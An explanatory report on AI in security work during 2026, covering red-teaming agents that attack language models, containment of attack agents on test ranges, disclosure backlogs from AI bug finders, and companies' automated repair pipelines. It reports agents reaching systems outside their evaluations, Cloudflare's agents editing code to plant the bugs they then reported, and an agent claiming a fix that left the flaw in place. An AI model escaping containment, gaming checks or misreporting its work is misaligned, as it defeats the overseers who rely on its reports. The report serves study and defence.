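Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an attack-only agent from the security firm Dreadnode that made 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours. It achieved its goals 85% of the time, according to a judge running on the same model as the attacker. Dreadnode chose the attacker's model partly because more cautious ones refused to write attacks in some sensitive categories. A red agent's own safeguards can therefore leave gaps in a test, and if the tester does not record the refusals, those gaps may look like good defence.

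Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *ACEA* that some methods train one model to both attack and defend, while others use two models so that learning to attack does not interfere with learning to defend. ACEA is an arena where anyone can connect an attacker and a defender and test them on a shared target model, which makes it easy to try different pairings.

ACEA also showed that a defence can be overrated in a simpler way, by getting credit for attacks that the target model refuses by itself. In one run of 30 rounds, a deliberately minimal defence scored 100% without blocking anything because the target refused every attack, and the same happened with a second target. Shen and colleagues therefore calculate a second score from only the rounds in which the defence blocked an attack or filtered the answer. The minimal defence scored zero on this measure. They also let the target respond to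 blocked attacks, without delivering the response, to find out whether those attacks would have worked. This check would also be useful for the web-service and network loops.

### What a safe test range needs

In 2026, agents in cyber evaluations reached systems outside their tests. A range for testing attack agents therefore needs limits that hold even if an agent ignores its instructions.

*Autonomous Red Team and Blue Team AI* (Farzulla and Maksakov, 2026) describes a fairly complete set of safeguards. Network rules let the red agent contact only the target, its language model, its reference library and the service that looks up network addresses. They block everything else, including the internet and neighbouring machines. The operating system's kernel enforces these rules, so they don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Each agent has limited processor time, memory and privileges, and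 the range logs every command.

Farzulla and Maksakov add a list of permitted tools, but the red agent's list has more than 2,000 entries, so the network rules probably provide most of the protection. However, each connection those rules permit is a possible way out.

The blue agent needs limits too, because it has permission to change the system. In this design, it records the system's state before each repair, tests the result and restores the old state if the test fails. A range should also restore the target between trials, so damage from one attack does not affect the results of the next trial.

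The scoring should heavily penalise a defender that breaks the service. Farzulla and Maksakov make availability 25% of the blue agent's score and add it to the other parts, so a defender that shut the service down could in principle still score 75%. The Cyber Grand Challenge multiplied the rest of the score by availability, so the same defender would have scored zero.

A test range also has to resemble the real system, but safety measures can make it less realistic. Amazon copies its production systems but leaves out customer data. RvB's containers had no internet access. Its agents also took turns, while real attackers and defenders act at the same time. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), agents attacked and defended simulated networks. The attackers were less stealthy than instructed, so the defenders' detection results are probably too good. How much a defending agent helped depended on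 the scenario and the quality of its actions.

Attack agents need supervision even when they run in isolation. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) tested them as a cheaper way to run defensive exercises and found that they were often unreliable, including in how they handled credentials. It recommends that experts oversee the agents and control which systems they may touch. These controls matter most when a test leaves the range, as when GPT-Red moved from the simulated vending machine to the real one.

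## 2026: vulnerability reports outrun repairs

On a test range, the blue agent can repair whatever the red agent breaks. But repairs to third-party software have to wait for its maintainers, and in 2026 AI systems found flaws in such software much faster than maintainers fixed them.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix their own software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of the risk of misuse. It also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

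Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, gives early results for both groups. The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In the open-source projects, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them.

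Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were only a few weeks old, some maintainers had probably patched flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to design patches. Anthropic also put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but 455 of the 530 were still open, so that average can cover only the quickest repairs.

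By May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 projects, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). In November, the dashboard listed 5,087 reports to 680 projects, out of 37,966 possible flaws, and 629 of the reported flaws had been patched (Anthropic, 2026).

Part of the backlog builds up before anyone reports the flaws to maintainers. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the other flaws were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic attributes much of the rest to a shortage of people to handle them.

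In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Both arrangements shift the work of checking reports from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the company lowered its count of reports in November after discovering that many repeated its other findings, so some maintainers had presumably checked the same flaw twice.

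### Sending the fix with the report

OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet in June. ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program* quotes OpenAI's reasoning: "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone." Security researchers use OpenAI's models to look for flaws, then check the findings, remove duplicates and develop patches before a maintainer sees anything, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says the researchers also help projects write tests and set up workflows to use afterwards.

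Trail of Bits (2026) counted 37 merged changes and 27 awaiting a decision after the first week. Not all 37 closed a security hole, since the merged work included new tests, scanning tools and features that maintainers had wanted for a while (Trail of Bits, *Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026). The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python web library, wrote eight of the fixes themselves after receiving private reports.

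By August the programme covered 70 codebases. Trail of Bits listed 2,036 potential bugs, of which 466 had a merged fix and 213 had a fix waiting for the maintainer. The other 1,357, two-thirds of the total, apparently had no fix yet, although the purpose of the programme was to produce fixes. Maintainers had merged 69% of the 679 fixes, but these covered only 23% of the potential bugs.

Maintainers seem to like the reports they get. One maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits was sent nine new vulnerabilities in four days and thought the reports were better than any others that year. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so the comments may not be representative.

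### What share of reports led to a fix

Lbath and colleagues collected results from several programmes, some of which predate language models. These include syzbot, an automatic fuzzer for the Linux kernel, and Project Zero, a team of human researchers at Google.

| Programme | Reports | Fixed | Share fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
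| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Big Sleep's fixed share is nearly four times Patch the Planet's, but the age of the reports alone could produce a gap this large, so it doesn't show that Big Sleep is better at getting flaws fixed. If maintainers fixed every report after exactly 100 days, a programme that sent all its reports last year would have a fixed share of 100%, while one that sent 1,000 reports 150 days ago and 3,000 reports 50 days ago would have a share of 25%.

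Many of Anthropic's reports are probably recent. Its public ledger, which has an entry for each flaw the company has reported or plans to report, listed 2,096 reported but unfixed flaws in September and 4,866 in November. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, so the exact dates are uncertain.

The targets also differ. Big Sleep's 87 reports are few enough for people to follow up on each one, while Anthropic's went to 680 projects, some of which may have only one volunteer. Projects that join OSS-Fuzz have already agreed to receive its reports and set up their software for it, so they may be unusually willing to fix bugs.

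Repair times also depend on severity, because maintainers will reasonably leave minor flaws until later. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. A finder who overstates severity may expect a faster repair than the maintainer thinks is needed.

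Finally, some reports are wrong and will never lead to a fix. Patch the Planet's total includes reports that researchers or maintainers closed during triage, the initial sorting. Anthropic warns that its direct reports may contain false positives. The share fixed is five times as high among reports that outside firms reviewed, but review may not be the reason, because Anthropic gives those firms the most serious flaws first.

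Between 2019 and 2023, kernel developers fixed only about a quarter of syzbot's reports within 90 days, so low fix rates for bulk reports are not new.

### 217 fixes or 629

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, cites 217 fixes for Anthropic in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), far fewer than the 629 in the survey table's two Anthropic rows combined. Anthropic reported both numbers on the same day.

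The dashboard lists 629 reported flaws as "patched upstream", meaning that a maintainer has since released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. The ledger lists 217 entries as "fixed". In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compares the two counts and treats the 217 as a subset of the 629.

The choice of denominator changes the result even more.

| Fixes | Divided by 37,966 possible flaws | Divided by 5,087 reports |
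| --- | --- | --- |
| 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| 629 patched upstream | 1.7% | 12.4% |

In VulnCheck's headline comparison (top left cell), flaws that nobody has told maintainers about count as failures to fix, and many of the 37,966 may not be real. The bottom right cell is the fairest measure of what maintainers have done with the reports, but even by that measure about seven in eight remain open.

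Anthropic does not explain why the ledger lists fewer fixes than the dashboard. Disclosure delays probably explain some of the gap, because the ledger reveals a flaw's details only when its disclosure window closes, normally 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch. But these delays cannot easily explain all of it, because the ledger still had only 217 fixes nearly eight weeks after Garrity found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard in early September. Slow updates to the ledger may account for the rest.

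This also undermines VulnCheck's claim that maintainers fixed just 15 more flaws between September and November. The dashboard's count rose by 208. VulnCheck's own search found 442 CVE records that it attributes to Anthropic, which also suggests that 217 is too low.

VulnCheck also seems to have misread the rise in duplicates, from 2 to about 1,670, as a sign that other people are finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic delays its reports. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that repeats another of its own. Garrity's September article is better evidence for VulnCheck's concern, because it identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

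VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen notes, and Anthropic sells the models, so both have an interest in how people read these numbers. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic had released too few details for anyone to check its claims. The ledger now allows some checks, but outsiders still can't see what the commercial partners found or fixed in their own products.

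### More records, but the same time to fix

The surge extends well beyond Anthropic. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026, and the increase remained when the researchers compared only the same issuers and types of flaw.

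It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Only 2,290 of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, but most records do not name any tool. Something does seem to have changed for the people who own the code, since vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many records about their own products as a year earlier. From 2019 to 2025, that number never grew by a factor of more than 1.3 in a year. Records from third parties, such as independent researchers, grew by a factor of only 1.6. Finding flaws also seems to have become easier for newcomers, since 70% of the credits in 2026 went to people or groups with no earlier credit.

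Repair times stayed roughly steady. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors, gives vendors 120 days to produce a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time to release a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. The latest quarter's median was 148 days, the highest in the series, but that quarter's data cover only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

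The median can stay stable while the number of unfixed reports grows, because it includes only flaws that vendors fixed. If a vendor fixes 100 flaws in 100 days each, the median is 100 days, whether it received only those 100 reports or another 200 that it ignored. The sample also contains no advisory that credits an AI system, and the 120-day deadline probably keeps the median close to where it has always been.

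Chrome's developers, by contrast, have become faster at fixing outside reports. The median time was 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Reports that named an AI system took 16 to 26 days. Chrome has a large paid security team, which most open-source projects lack.

### What changed for curl

Stenberg, curl's maintainer, spent 2025 complaining about invalid AI-written reports. Few of that year's reports were valid, and in January 2026 Stenberg announced the end of curl's bug bounty.

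The reports then improved. In May, Mythos Preview produced five "confirmed" findings in curl. Hours of checking showed that one was a low-severity vulnerability, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. By October, according to Lbath and colleagues, Stenberg was describing a high volume of high-quality reports, mostly about low- and medium-severity flaws.

Good reports also became a problem in large numbers, because coordinated disclosure requires maintainers to handle each flaw in private, which takes a lot of effort for a minor bug. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues. The reason Cornelißen quotes is the "avalanche" of reports.

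The improvement was also uneven. In November Stenberg had 45 new reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck gives the status of 34: curl rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. The maintainer had to check the reports because they came from the scanner that skips Anthropic's outside review. Other projects have had better results. The cryptography library wolfSSL, for example, confirmed 97% of the reports it received.

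Other projects are reconsidering how long to keep flaws secret. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat a bug they find with a language model as public, presumably because someone else could find it the same way. An older estimate put the chance that another person would find a secret flaw at about 5.7% a year. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP within six weeks.

Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for high and critical flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline and requires an engineer to review every automated finding before the company reports it. Chrome could probably meet a 30-day limit, but for a maintainer who has already asked Anthropic to slow down, details could become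 public before there is a patch.

### Can repairs catch up?

People disagree about whether fixing all these bugs will eventually make software safe. Anthropic expects defenders to gain the advantage over time. It argues in its May report that models like Mythos Preview will let developers catch flaws before they release their code, and that the dangerous period is the one before then, when people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly.

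The best evidence for this comes from organisations that repair their own code. Anthropic's business customers used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, many more than open-source maintainers had patched by then. These customers didn't have to persuade an outside maintainer to accept each fix. The growth in vendors' own CVE records also supports this. But this evidence doesn't show that attackers gain less, since they can use similar models.

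Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro emphasize repair capacity more in their 2026 paper, *Demystifying the Mythos or disrupting bugonomics?* Lbath and colleagues cite it for the argument that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to fixing them. If so, a better bug finder can reduce the number of repairs. Suppose half the reports are real, and a volunteer with 40 hours a month needs an hour to check each report and four hours to fix each real flaw.

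| Reports a month | Hours spent checking | Real flaws | Flaws fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 30 | 30 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

If someone else removed the false reports and supplied good patches that each took two hours to review, the volunteer could fix all 20 flaws in the last row. This is the argument for Patch the Planet's approach, and it depends heavily on the patches being good.

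Alex Gaynor, a software security engineer, doubts that even fast repairs would be enough. Lbath and colleagues cite Gaynor's *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) for the view that fixing one bug at a time does not converge, and they attribute a similar view to an April post by Stenberg. "Vulnpocalypse" is a nickname for the surge, which other practitioners expect to end once AI systems have searched the existing code.

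These two views are more compatible than they sound. Suppose a large program contains 1,000 flaws. Each year, developers add 100 more and people find and fix 10% of the total, so the total stays at 1,000. Then AI raises that share to 50%.

| Year with AI | Flaws at the start | Found and fixed | New flaws | Flaws at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| 2 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
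| 3 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 4 | 300 | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Long run | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The surge ends, as the forecasters expect, and the number of fixes returns to 100 a year. But the program never has fewer than 200 flaws. In general:

flaws remaining in the long run = new flaws per year ÷ share found and fixed per year

The total can get close to zero only if developers add fewer flaws. If they added 20 a year instead of 100, the long-run total would be 40. Repair capacity matters just as much in the early years. If maintainers could fix only 100 flaws a year, the total would stay at 1,000 no matter how many the AI found.

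In real software, some flaws are much harder to find than others, codebases grow, and bad patches add new flaws. Earlier findings conflict on whether flaws run out. One study found no clear depletion in mature software, while another found that flaws declined in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits.

Among the CVE records for which Lbath and colleagues could date the faulty code, reports of high or critical flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent from July to October 2026 as in 2025. This increase is consistent with a sweep of old code, but it doesn't show how many old flaws remain. The number of CVE records was still rising in October, and outside the Linux kernel, the age of the flaw is known for only 2 to 3% of records.

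The evidence that developers can add fewer flaws is stronger. Memory-safe programming languages prevent most errors like the picture reader's unchecked copy. As Google moved new Android code to such languages, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Old code is harder to convert. In the studies that Lbath and colleagues cite, language models have so far translated programs of only a few thousand lines from C to safe Rust.

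Lbath and colleagues recommend that finders send only confirmed reports, each with a proposed fix, and that funders spend more on review and patches than on finding more bugs. They call this advice their own deduction, not tested against the records. It fits the experience of Cornelißen, who runs a much smaller AI bug search and checks every finding before reporting it. Cornelißen says maintainers have fixed 80% of the search's 120 reports.

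## Late 2026: companies run the loop on their own software

A company that finds a flaw in its own software can merge and release the fix without waiting for an overloaded volunteer maintainer. If it also runs the software, it can install the fix itself. During 2026 several companies built AI pipelines that cover most of the steps from finding a flaw to installing the fix. OpenAI published its design in September.

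### OpenAI's Defense Factory

OpenAI's pipeline, the Defense Factory, grew out of an internal "code red", which OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes as a security sprint run with the urgency of an incident response. The sprint took priority over everything except critical business operations, and more than 250 people worked on over 100 service areas. On the first day, they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues, before they had a complete list of systems or the teams responsible for them.

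Agents then took over more of the routine work.

| Stage | What the agents do | What OpenAI reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | Link each exposed service to its code and its owners | No figure |
| Discovery | Scan the code, explore possible attacks and add existing vulnerability reports | No figure |
| Triage and validation | Merge duplicates and try to reproduce each flaw in a running copy of the service | 37% of findings were duplicates, 19.5% reproduced, and 0.81% were false positives after validation |
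| Ownership | Send the evidence to a named team | Teams accepted 90.6% of assignments |
| Repair | Write a patch, test it against running services and send it for review | Engineers rolled back 0.53% of fixes |
| Retest | Try the flaw again on the deployed system | No figure |

OpenAI builds a fresh copy of the service for each run and discards it afterwards, so that one test can't contaminate the next. Setting up these copies became a bottleneck. A proof can fail because the flaw isn't real or because the copy lacks some component, and OpenAI had to learn to distinguish the two. At a reproduction rate of 19.5%, 1,000 findings would yield 195 for engineers to fix, of which about two would be false if the false-positive rate refers to the reproduced flaws. That is an excellent rate for the engineers, but the loop may be setting aside real flaws among the 805 findings it could not reproduce.

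Research benchmarks leave out the ownership stage because they have no teams. In a large company, a confirmed flaw can wait a long time for someone to take responsibility for it. At OpenAI, people looked up the owners at first. The company then made its records of services and teams searchable by agents and left the ambiguous cases to people. About one assignment in eleven still fails.

Follow-up checks then found that some merged patches had not reached every machine. After a small trial, OpenAI expanded its checks on deployed fixes and had the system post a comment whenever a check confirmed one. It did not let the system reopen issues automatically, because a retest may also fail on a server that is still waiting for its update. This final stage is the least finished. OpenAI lists independent retesting among the Factory's benefits, but still describes the production checks in the workflow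 as "proposed".

### What a rollback rate misses

A rollback rate of 0.53% is about one fix in 190. Engineers usually roll back a fix because it broke something, such as a page that no longer loads. An incomplete fix may break nothing. If a patch to the picture reader missed the thumbnails, every picture would still open, and the patch would count as a success until someone noticed the flaw.

Gatti tested agents on fixing known vulnerabilities. In one case, the agent edited the right file, passed every regression test and reported that it had fixed the bug, but the same flaw remained in a different branch of the code. Gatti saw this kind of failure repeatedly, across models and tasks.

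The number of such patches could be much larger than the number of rollbacks. If OpenAI's agents left the same share of fixes incomplete as the human developers in Li and Paxson's study, about 70 of every 1,000 fixes would be incomplete, and the rollback rate could still be 0.53%. Rollbacks would mostly catch patches that fix the flaw but wrongly change the program's behaviour. In 1Password's study, patches that left or added a flaw were more than twice as common as those.

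The rate can also err in the other direction, because an engineer who withdraws a whole release may remove good fixes with it. Recent fixes have also had little time to cause problems. OpenAI doesn't report the number of fixes or how long it monitored them. A more useful figure would be the share of deployed fixes that still work when a second attacker tries other ways to exploit the same flaw.

### Cloudflare's 128 repositories

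Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, published a similar pipeline in June. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) traces it to about 450 lines of instructions that one agent followed on one code repository. A single run found only about half the bugs that several runs would find, and if it crashed, it had to start again. Within about six weeks, Cloudflare had split the work among many agents, with a database to store their results, and was scanning 128 repositories.

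One model looks for flaws and a different one checks its findings, which reduces the risk that both make the same mistakes. Cloudflare reports unusually complete figures on what happens to the findings.

| Step | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Raw candidates | 20,799 |
| Survived validation | About 12,057 |
| Total after adding findings from another scanner | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
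| Set aside as low-risk or in the wrong repository | 1,154 |
| Left for engineers to fix | 7,245 |

Some of the checks exist because the agents cheated. An agent would edit the source code so that its exploit worked, then report the bug it had just created. Cloudflare now runs each proof on an untouched copy of the code. An agent must also state who the attacker is and which security boundary the flaw crosses, which removes findings such as "someone who can write to the database can write to the database". A separate agent, which cannot file findings of its own, then tries to disprove the finding.

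Next, an agent reads Cloudflare's internal documents and settings to work out whether an attacker could reach the flaw in production. Another adapts the proposed patch to the project's style and runs a test that must fail before the patch and pass after it. It usually runs only the test for that flaw, but runs the full test suite when it can't run that test separately. This is roughly the second of CLASP's five levels of verification, at which the original exploit no longer works. The process therefore relies heavily on the person reviewing the patch to notice other routes to the fault or damage to other features.

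Cloudflare says that reviewing and merging fixes is now the bottleneck. In its example of a typical repository of about 30,000 lines of code, the agents take around 14 hours to scan the code and propose fixes for 80 bugs. About ten of the fixes are urgent and take five days to reach production. The rest take 15 to 20 days because Cloudflare rolls them out gradually to avoid breaking its service. Making the agents twice as fast would save only about seven hours.

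The example is an illustration rather than an average, and Cloudflare does not say how many of the 7,245 findings its engineers have fixed. Its agents also asked for missing tools, machines or settings 25,472 times, in one case for a virtual machine running the FreeBSD operating system. OpenAI had a similar problem with its test copies, so a company adopting either design would probably spend much of its effort providing what the agents need to work.

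### Ramp, Mozilla, Chrome and Microsoft

Ramp, which makes software for managing business spending, fixed about 100 issues in six days. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* says that agents found, validated and patched the issues and that people reviewed the proposed changes. But the web address of Ramp's own post contains the words "100 vulnerabilities patched with 0 humans". Both could be right if "0 humans" refers only to writing the patches. Without the severity of the issues or the number of failed attempts, the figure mainly shows that a company can make many fixes quickly when its engineers are ready to review them.

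According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, after it gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks. Anthropic notes that Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, a number equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025.

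Lbath and colleagues found that Mozilla, Chrome and Microsoft had each released many times more fixes for their own code than before. For Microsoft, they compared the security updates of October 2025 and October 2026. These counts don't measure how many flaws remain. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for scanning one's own code as moderate, better than for most other defences that use language models, because three organisations reported similar results.

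### The steps that people still approve

All the companies that describe their approval steps keep a person between the patch and the live system.

| Company | What people approve |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | New entries in the issue tracker, consequential code changes and deployment |
| Cloudflare | Every proposed code change before merging, and anything that writes to production |
| Ramp | Every pull request, by OpenAI's account |

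Mozilla staff helped Anthropic decide which kinds of findings deserved a bug report, and Mozilla then shipped the fixes. The totals for Firefox, Chrome and Windows don't include who approved each patch, so it is unclear from them whether Mozilla, Google or Microsoft has automated approval.

OpenAI distinguishes between how much work an agent may do and what it may change, so an agent can investigate thousands of findings alone without being allowed to merge any code. The company started with small batches that people checked, then removed manual steps as the results improved.

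Network defence follows the same pattern. In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI president Brockman says AI now examines almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person sees them. OpenAI is connecting more of those alerts to limited automatic responses, while people still make the decisions with the greatest impact.

Cloudflare calls human review non-negotiable, partly because it needs a record of who approved each change and partly because a model can fix a security bug while breaking an unrelated feature. But a reviewer facing thousands of patches may start approving them too quickly. None of the three companies reports how often its reviewers reject a patch, which would be the best sign of whether the review still works.

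### Why it helps to own the code

An outside researcher usually sees only the source code, while the owner also has the tests, the settings and often a working copy of the whole service. Cloudflare, for example, can look up whether a vulnerable route receives traffic from the internet. A volunteer with the same model would have to guess, and might send the maintainer a report about code that no attacker can reach.

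The owner can also require someone to act. OpenAI's playbook advises companies to pause lower-priority projects, name an executive responsible for the work and begin urgent fixes in the first week of a six-week plan, while other teams are still building the inventory. Nobody can order the unpaid maintainer of an open-source library to do this. Since most bugs reported in bulk to outside maintainers remain unfixed, Lbath and colleagues conclude that AI discovery seems to help most where the finder can also make the fix, though they don't attribute this to ownership alone.

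The third advantage is that a company controls its own releases. Brockman gives the small example of a personal website, where an agent found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and spent an hour fixing them, including by changing the Cloudflare settings and moving the site off Amazon's servers. The agent didn't have to wait for a maintainer, a release schedule or a customer. Brockman's static site is about as easy a case as anyone could choose, though, and many of the issues were probably harmless by themselves.

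Companies that distribute their software have less control over when fixes are installed. OpenAI can install a fix on its own servers, but Mozilla has to wait for people to restart Firefox. Even a company that runs all its software itself depends on libraries that other people maintain, so part of the backlog described in the previous section affects it too.

### A published fix shows attackers where to look

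A patch also helps people find the flaw it fixes. In the picture reader, the fix adds a check where the program reads the length of a caption, and anyone who compares the old and new versions can see that the old one had no such check. This puts users who still run the old version in more danger than before. If a loop stops when someone merges the patch, it can leave these users exposed.

For open-source software, the delay includes both the wait for a new version and the time users take to install it, because the fix often appears in the public code before the release. For 18 Firefox patches that Anthropic studied, the median wait for the release was 19 days. Microsoft publishes its fixes and updates together, so attackers don't see a fix before users can install it. Even with Windows Autopatch, a fairly fast service for managing company computers, a patch typically takes seven days to reach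 90% of devices, and the forced restart comes on day 11.

Automatic updates speed up patching, but it still takes weeks. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which silent updates took 27 days to patch half of them, compared with 41 days for manual updates.

Outsiders normally can't read a fix to private code on a company's own servers, so Cloudflare's slow rollout is less dangerous than the same delay would be in Firefox. An attacker could still find the flaw independently, and a forgotten server would stay vulnerable, so the retest has to run on the deployed system.

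### How quickly AI can use a published fix

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn a fix into an exploit for an "N-day", a flaw that is already public but not yet patched everywhere. In October the research group Epoch AI ran a related test with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises the results.

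| | Anthropic: Firefox | Anthropic: Windows | Epoch AI: Firefox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos Preview | GLM 5.3 |
| Target | 18 fixes to one component | 21 fixes, without source code | Six releases of the browser |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 | One for each release |
| Time | First in under an hour, all in about 12 hours | Before the update would have reached managed devices | At least 12 hours, with a limit of 48 |
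| Cost of each | Not given | About $2,000 | About $1,000 |

Both groups checked that the exploits worked. In Anthropic's Firefox test, an exploit had to read a secret that the component should not have been able to reach, and it had to work only on the unpatched version. In the Windows test, an exploit had to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14.

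The tests were easier than real attacks in some ways. Anthropic used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser or its protections. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has access to the computer. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

Epoch AI's test was more realistic, because visiting a web page was enough for the exploit to read a file on the visitor's computer. But on the most recent versions, the published fixes weren't enough, and GLM 5.3 also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research as a whole, so the $1,000 is what another attack costs once the preparation is complete. Similar attempts on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

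The studies weaken the case for relying on restricted models. OpenAI uses the term "defender's window" for the period when defenders have better models than attackers. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 four months after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview. In an Anthropic comparison that Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM 5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview.

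Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but that may still be too slow. If a fix becomes public at a random time during the week and ships in the next release, there is a 71% chance that it will be public for more than two days before that release. Epoch AI allowed at most two days for any of its Firefox attacks. In practice, a fix may also miss the next release.

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to the main release faster. Keeping fixes private conflicts with the way many open-source projects work, and with the Linux maintainers' recent request to treat bugs found by language models as public. Releasing fixes faster leaves less time to catch a bad patch before it reaches everyone, which is why Cloudflare spreads its less urgent fixes over weeks.

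A temporary firewall rule can reduce the conflict by blocking known attacks while engineers test the code patch, although a different attack on the same flaw may get past the rule. One of Cloudflare's products proposes both rules and patches, and uses live traffic and recent attacks to prioritize flaws.

### Are real attacks getting faster?

In November Google's threat intelligence researchers reported the first case they had seen of attackers turning patches into exploits with no person in the loop. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a tool that continuously compared versions of popular web software, drafted exploits for likely flaws and ran them. The researchers found it on a server that also held stolen data. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets.

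The discovery shows that somebody was using the method. The same server held other attack tools, so it is unclear how much of the stolen data came from this one. Riley also reports that security researchers used language models to write exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, a print management program, within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably used language models began hitting hundreds of organisations. Other attackers had used the flaws before anyone disclosed them.

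Public data do not yet show a general acceleration, since the median time from a CVE record to a listing in CISA's catalogue has stayed at a few days. In Lbath and colleagues' sample, 24 to 30% of flaws each year were listed on or before the day their CVE record appeared, with no trend. That share should have risen if attackers often worked from fixes that were public but not yet released, because the CVE record usually appears with the release.

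But the sample covers only records published up to mid-July 2026. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in August, and Google found the autonomous tool in the following months. The sample is good evidence that attacks did not speed up sharply in the first half of the year, but it can't show whether they did in the autumn.

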